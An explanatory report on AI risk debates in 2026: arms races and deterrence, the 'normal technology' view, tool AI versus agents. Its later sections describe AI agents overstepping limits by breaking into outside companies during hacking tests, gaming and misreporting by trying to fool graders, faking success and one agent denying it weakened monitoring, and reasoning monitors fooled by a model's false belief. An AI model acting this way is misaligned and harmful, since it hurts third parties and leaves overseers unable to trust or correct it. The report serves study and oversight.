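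At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the one that started it. Even if the United States won, its monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator there.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons because people seemed too slow, and the Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a launch. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A country that feared falling permanently behind might attack while it still could. Taiwan increases these risks because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

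Careful development takes longer than careless development, so a race increases the danger of losing control. Developers in a race have less time for safety research and more reason to keep their work secret, and secrecy makes it harder for rivals to cooperate. The least cautious project may then decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects working towards AGI in 37 countries, and several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

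Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would instead make AI safer, because the leader could use some of its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to slow down. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. A lead can still help, since a developer with a rival close behind has less time to fix a fault. But it improves safety only if the leader gives some of it up, and the fear that justified the race also gives the leader a reason to keep all of it.

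Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They point out that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which would be odd behaviour in an all-out race. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. This is an example of the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei never discusses this problem and makes such a conflict more likely by stressing hostility towards China. This is a good criticism, though Amodei's fear of what an autocracy would do with powerful AI doesn't depend on whether China is racing now.

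### Would nuclear weapons still protect other countries?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would end nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production before anyone can use it.

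Simple arithmetic supports Fearon, because an attacker has to be almost perfect. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per submarine, the chance is 90 per cent. That still leaves one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

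That calculation treats each submarine as a separate problem. Amodei suggests attacks that could disable much of a deterrent at once, such as hacking the satellites that detect missile launches or manipulating the people who operate the weapons. He also thinks a government might take over another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without giving that country a clear moment to threaten nuclear war. Neither he nor Fearon can test these claims, since they concern AI that doesn't exist. Fearon does show that a list of possible superweapons falls far short of establishing a strategic monopoly. But a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

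### Would spies keep any lead short?

Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage brief. A trained model is a set of files, so someone who copies them gets the result of work that may have cost billions of dollars. If China could steal each new American model within weeks, neither country could expect a lasting monopoly, and there would be less to gain from a race.

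The pace of research and the supply of chips both limit this argument. If AI research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, so theft would have to be quick and repeated to keep two countries level. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model at scale, and Amodei believes China is several years behind the United States in making the best chips in quantity.

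Stealing the plotters' AI model would also do little to stop a coup. A foreign government that stole it might be able to resist the plotters, but the citizens, courts and soldiers in the plotters' own country still wouldn't have it.

### Would anyone believe the threat of sabotage?

Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could disable a major AI project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

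A rough formula shows how much the timing matters. An attack is worth the risk only if

p × s × L > q × W

Here p is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise lead to domination, s is the chance that the attack prevents this, L is how bad domination would be, q is the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war, and W is how bad the war would be. Suppose war would be twice as bad as domination and an attack has an even chance of working. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of leading to domination, the attacker should accept no more than a 2.5 per cent risk of war. If the chance of domination is 80 per cent, the acceptable risk rises to 20 per cent.

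These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a lot, including the danger that the rival loses control of its AI. But the formula suggests that the threat is least believable early on, when there is time to negotiate, and most believable near the end, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, and governments may not agree on which training run crosses the line.

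Secret sabotage carries less risk of war, but it is a poor warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. An attack that looks like a software bug may delay a project, but it won't make the victim fear another attack. A government whose training run failed by accident might also blame a rival and retaliate. Inspections would reduce both problems, but rivals would have to let each other into some of their most secret buildings. MAIM therefore depends more on cooperation than the word "default" suggests.

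Even a perfectly stable standoff between governments would not protect citizens from their own government. Amodei compares the result to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which rival powers can't defeat each other but each represses its own people. Citizens without powerful AI of their own would find it very hard to overthrow such a government.

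## The view that AI will remain a tool under human control

A coup plotter or a misaligned AI system could seize control only if advanced AI capabilities quickly translated into real-world power. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that they will. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while remaining under human control.

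Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" without meaning that its effects will be minor. They describe it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present their essay as a worldview and its forecasts as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They don't try to look very far ahead, and write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

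### Why better models take years to change much

The essay separates three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns the method into a product, and diffusion spreads the product through society. In a legal example from Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, training the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and the slower process of people and organisations adapting to the product.

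| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Some skills need real-world experience, which is slow, costly or dangerous to collect |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | The product has to work reliably for people who can't check its output |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | People need time to learn the tool, and safety rules restrict risky uses |
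| Adaptation | People have software made for themselves alone | Organisations have to change jobs, procedures and sometimes laws |

Reliability is a bigger obstacle than it sounds. If an agent gets 99 per cent of its steps right and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37 per cent of the time. Tests can also overstate reliability. The American company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and set off many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

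Even a technology that works may require changes to the workplace before it brings large gains. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is an incoherent idea. The usual picture ranks minds on a single scale, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and a superintelligence far above. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more of it than people did ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and more knowledge. In their view, AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and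 people who also have AI.

From this, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that trained people, especially in teams with some simple software, will stay about as good as AI at forecasting political events and at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think the tasks themselves limit performance, and that extra intelligence won't help much.

"Incoherent" is too strong, because Bostrom's definition compares results in one domain after another and doesn't need a single scale. The distinction between capability and power is more useful because it points to something developers can control. A brilliant system with no bank account, internet connection or robots can't do much. But companies pay for agents because agents can act, and every permission to spend money or run code gives an agent a little power. Whether the view holds therefore depends heavily on how carefully people grant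 those permissions.

### Control by ordinary means

The essay borrows methods of controlling AI from engineering and computer security. These are alternatives to giving AI the right goals or approving everything it does, which many people in the debate assume are the only options. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use. Under the "principle of least privilege", a system gets only the permissions its job requires. Fail-safes make it stop harmlessly when something breaks, and circuit breakers halt it when its behaviour looks abnormal, as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash.

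A company could apply all of these controls to an agent that pays its bills. The agent prepares the payments, but the bank sends money only to approved suppliers and only up to a limit. An accountant checks a sample each week, and all payments stop if the daily total suddenly triples. They would work whatever goals the agent had. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory work shifted from lifting loads to running machines.

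Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary commercial testing to catch a badly misaligned system early. In their view, an AI that would wreck the world to make paperclips misunderstands instructions so badly that it would fail at small jobs too, and nobody would give it important ones. This argument works better for an incompetent system than for a deceptive one, which would behave well on small jobs in order to get important ones. They regard deception as a serious engineering problem that researchers can work on before and after release. That position is reasonable as long as the tests improve as fast as the models do.

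### Why they would stop misuse downstream

A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketing department or a fraudster will send it. If developers train it to refuse, they inconvenience the marketing department, and the fraudster can rephrase the request or use another model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety isn't a property of a model by itself. They want the main defences placed where an attack would do harm. Email providers can filter fraudulent messages and browsers can block fake websites, whether or not AI wrote them. Software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own products before attackers do.

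Two cases in Anthropic's reports support them. Claude's training didn't stop the Chinese state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's safeguards let through the grant application for virus research. However, Anthropic caught the hackers by watching how they used Claude, which no email filter could have done.

The argument also applies better to common crimes than to rare disasters. Banks can learn from last month's frauds, but defences against an engineered virus have to exist before the first attack. Safeguards that give defenders even a few more months are therefore more valuable in biology than in fraud.

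### What the 2026 restatement concedes

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University while announcing a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They say many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who rely on slowing the technology down. They say defenders of the status quo take the bottlenecks seriously but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. The three researchers want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

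Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years whoever discovers the drug. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about trials but ask how to make them faster. In a hypothetical case, a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait seven years. If reforms also halved the testing time, the wait would fall to three and a half years.

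The restatement concedes that AI will probably keep improving quickly and that very capable models will probably remain widely available. It takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though its authors doubt the model of progress behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion. It also says that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". This is consistent with the 2025 essay, which opposed drastic measures to restrain superintelligence rather than reforms to hospitals or courts, but a reader of that essay might have expected an easier transition.

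Kapoor and colleagues still hold the central claim that people and organisations will determine the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. They also still see alignment as only one defence among many, and say that resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, should become central.

Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters disagree less than they appear to. In their joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), they expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029, even as its economic effect grows to rival that of the internet. They also agree that alignment remains unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself.

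All this makes the word "normal" hard to interpret. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the future Narayanan describes could include AI making most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple. People turned to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and the post raises the question of what they would turn to if AI did the mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people would supervise AI. The two-and-a-half-minute official in the account of gradual disempowerment also supervises AI, so their answer depends on supervisors having the time and knowledge to refuse.

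### LeCun and Newport

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, doubts that current AI is on the way to superintelligence. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) and regards large language models as a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build "world models", which are meant to learn how their surroundings work and predict what will happen next. He now chairs his own company, AMI Labs.

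At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. He said that current models mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, and that developers can adjust them to withhold dangerous answers. He also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He thinks that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet aircraft.

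Mathematics and software are large exceptions because AI research consists mostly of them. LeCun hopes that world models will replace language models, but his criticism of language models does not show whether people could control world models, which should be better at acting in the physical world. His point about gradual progress is a stronger argument against a sudden seizure of power than against a slow transfer of it.

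He blames this year's incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated computer environments where companies test AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A leak explains how an agent got out, but not why it then broke into other organisations' systems.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in 2026, after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will design their own successors, which he sees as a way to avoid discussing technical details.

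But Newport thinks that believing in superintelligence makes companies reckless. Over the summer, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, OpenAI took a common type of agent, gave it dangerous abilities, removed restrictions and ran many copies behind weak barriers to score well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more harm of this kind and considers it entirely avoidable.

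Newport's warning about recklessness would hold even if superintelligence turned out to be possible. His confidence that it is many breakthroughs away is harder to defend, because he doesn't name the breakthroughs. One of his readers pointed out that in early 2026 the best models scored at most 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent. The same reader objected that the problem isn't confined to two eccentric companies, because models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi series had also escaped their sandboxes.

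Some people who call AI a tool also expect superintelligence. Batra, in *AI is a tool, not an agent*, thinks superintelligence is inevitable and that AI will stay a tool only if people keep it under control. Batra wants societies to do this so that they can use superintelligence on problems such as pandemics.

### How the view has fared in 2026

Programmers have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. Newport himself says that millions of them use agents every day. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, which people had only hoped for or feared a year earlier. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that Kapoor helped design, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in only once, when the agent forgot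 where it had stored some login details.

AI companies have gone further. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of its code, and the share has risen since. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they would previously have done in two, and that AI help with coding accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up. Without that help, the models would have made about 1.2 years of progress. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version to keep it from competitors.

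AI's proofs of famous open problems in mathematics are evidence against the view that models can only rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which never relied on AI staying weak. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

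The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

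A score of 65 per cent doesn't save 65 per cent of the labour, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch tested newer models in November, and again none met its standard for employees on any task (Kelly Hong of Epoch, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better human work.

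Those results support the view less than they first appear to. Epoch drops a task once AI can do it, as it did with basic charts, so the remaining tasks are ones that AI fails. And if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of real freelance projects AI could complete to a client's standard had risen from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent by July 2026.

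Research matters most because an intelligence explosion would require AI to do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The people who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers earned clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets. When AI reviewers criticised their work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

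This was a small test, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor were also among the researchers, which gave them a stake in the result. The test used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. But a separate Epoch test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented, and the best agents achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's benefit.

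AI companies' own measurements also fall short of the forecasts. A model's "task horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the measured ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

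Narayanan says AI might overcome these weaknesses soon, and his case doesn't depend on them. He argues that several steps separate delegating tasks to AI from an intelligence explosion, and that none of them follows automatically from the one before. Companies still need programmers, who were expected to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. These companies release software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that users are better off. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

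Narayanan expects people to keep the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, even if AI could do every task that people know how to specify. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts much of what he and Kapoor say about benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that they still underestimate AI's impact. Programming offers some evidence for both sides. The early stages of adoption took about a year, much faster than "decades" suggests, but the adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expected to be slowest has barely begun.

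Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing and change course. He thinks this could break down if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than model size. OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. OpenAI and other leading companies also say they are building automated AI researchers.

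## Whether a superintelligent system would stay a tool

An automated AI researcher of the kind OpenAI wants to build would be an agent, because it would choose its own steps for days or weeks. Since at least 2012, people who worry about agents have looked for ways to get the benefits of very capable AI without building agents. They gained new reasons in 2026, when agents at several companies broke into outsiders' computers.

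### Karnofsky's tool AI

The best-known proposal came from Karnofsky, the co-head of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the institute, since renamed MIRI, for taking for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. His model was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

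Karnofsky split the work of such a program into two steps. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool shows its user the action, its probable effects and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he thought they could build a very intelligent system and leave out the part that acts. Such a system might help researchers work out how to make a safe agent.

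Yudkowsky replied within months that route planning is an unusually easy case. Nearly everyone agrees that a faster route is better, and a driver can check it against a map. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, so the program would have to select which ones to report. Selecting well would require an accurate model of what people care about, and building that model is much of the problem that Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

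The reply shows that a tool could give disastrous advice without any wish to deceive, but not that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. People can compare the advice of several systems or test a plan on a small scale before carrying it out, and they have less time to do either when an agent acts within seconds.

Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought a programmer who ignored conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed" would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the right response would be security measures to stop such people.

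Karnofsky was half right, since the chatbots of the early 2020s were tools in almost exactly his sense. They contained a lot of information and only answered questions. Because acting was a separate step, developers could leave it out, but they could also easily add it later. They did this by connecting a chatbot to a program that carried out its suggestions and returned the results. Customers were willing to pay for that, and companies gave the systems more permissions as they became more reliable. Karnofsky had also suggested gradually relaxing human review of a tool's data collection once experience had shown that it worked.

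### Why agents outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, set out the economic argument in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One advantage of agents is speed. If a job has 200 steps and an AI system needs five seconds for each, the system working alone finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving every step, the job takes almost seven hours, and the person's time makes up most of the cost.

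Branwen also argues that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard problem, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. If that is right, a company that sells only tools will fall behind even in the quality of its advice.

The market so far supports Branwen's argument, since the strongest public models now work as agents. But speed isn't always what matters most. Airliners can fly most of a route automatically, yet regulators still require pilots because a crash costs far more than a pilot's salary. Customers will pay for human approval when mistakes are expensive and they bear the cost themselves. When an agent breaks into somebody else's computer, though, most of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, so the market alone gives the agent's maker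 too little reason to slow it down.

### Separate services and a "Scientist AI"

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that superintelligence had to be a single mind with long-term aims. It could instead be a large collection of services, each of which does one limited job and then stops. One service might design a drug, another check it for side effects and another plan the trial. Such services could even speed up AI research, with some proposing changes to others and people deciding which changes to adopt.

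Drexler expected companies to build some agents too, but he claimed that the world wouldn't need a general-purpose agent to get superintelligent results. Commercial pressure has worked against specialised systems, because companies found it cheaper to train one large model that can write code, read contracts and translate than to build a separate system for each task. They still run these models as many separate jobs, each with a beginning and an end, so part of Drexler's picture holds as long as the jobs stay separate.

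Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, developed Karnofsky's idea into a more detailed design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world rather than act in it. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and assign a probability to each answer. The system would have no goals of its own. It would also treat what people write as evidence to explain, rather than learning to imitate it as an ordinary language model does.

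Like Karnofsky's tool, such a system would struggle to compete with agents for most work. Bengio and colleagues suggest also using it as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were above some limit. The limit would have to be very low. If it were one in a thousand, an agent that took 10,000 actions with risks just under the limit would still cause harm about ten times on average.

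The guardrail has the best commercial prospects of these designs, because a company can sell it along with its agents. OpenAI already offers customers a cruder version, in which one language model reviews another's riskier actions before they happen. Reviewers of this kind can fail by treating the agent's claims about itself as true, which Bengio's design is supposed to prevent. One of Anthropic's reviewers failed this way when the company tested it on a real case from 2026.

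### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and explained that, to measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and switched off the filters that normally block it. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

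Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructs what happened next. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

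Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. They could probably have submitted the flags and passed. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automatic grader would check their records for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some tried to alter the grader or the records of their own actions. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that most of these agents seemed to be looking for information about how the grader worked, though OpenAI had first thought they were looking for the answers.

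The agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also used a few customer accounts on other services and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

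OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to an earlier message board, and those on duty advised that the test could continue. After a related failure in early July, OpenAI took the affected software offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side.

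The technical report traces some of the behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also became more common.

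METR's account is independent in that it took no payment, but it had to agree the scope of the investigation with OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information. The investigators had far too much material to read and relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI's own report matches METR's on the main events and, if anything, gives a less flattering account of the weeks before them.

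### Anthropic's and Meta's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases among about 141,000 test runs, and in August the company found a fourth. In all four, Claude was asked to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computers and was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left the internet connection open, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products.

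| Model | What it did | Harm | How it read the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, in four separate runs | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
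| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library of programs | Fifteen real systems ran the software, and Claude entered a security company's network | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Eventually realised that the target was real, and stopped |

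Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had acted on false information. That was a natural reading of Mythos 5's written reasoning. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was fake. It took the date, 2026, as evidence that somebody had staged the scene.

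After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

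Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if that could cause harm. Even the research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Mythos 5 was in contact with real people's computers but reasoned that it was in a test. Safety researchers usually worry about the reverse mistake, in which a model recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning offers little protection against Mythos 5's kind of mistake. When Anthropic tried one on the Mythos 5 records, the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

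In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their figures may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

Meta's case came to light in early August. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another firm during a hacking test and changed its internal systems. A setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Irregular, the testing firm, had also built Anthropic's tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular said the model hadn't escaped from its environment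 or done anything sophisticated. Meta didn't name the affected company or identify the systems the model had entered, so outsiders can't judge the harm. The US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, said in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that she was surprised the companies hadn't watched these tests as they happened. This is a fair criticism of all three. They had removed safeguards to see how dangerous the models were, so they needed to contain the models securely and supervise them closely. Anthropic didn't notice its earliest case for about seven months.

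### Later cases and OpenAI's pause

In June 2026, outside any hacking test, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

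On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The direct damage seems to have been small, but these cases are in some ways more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anything, and monitoring is how a company finds out about other misbehaviour.

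Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The count is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave or how OpenAI compares with its rivals, because it depends on how hard a company looks and what it chooses to publish. Anthropic, for example, missed one of its four cases in its first search. The company then screened about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

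OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning on 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI stopped more kinds of work on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. From then until 1 October, it did not train or evaluate its most capable models.

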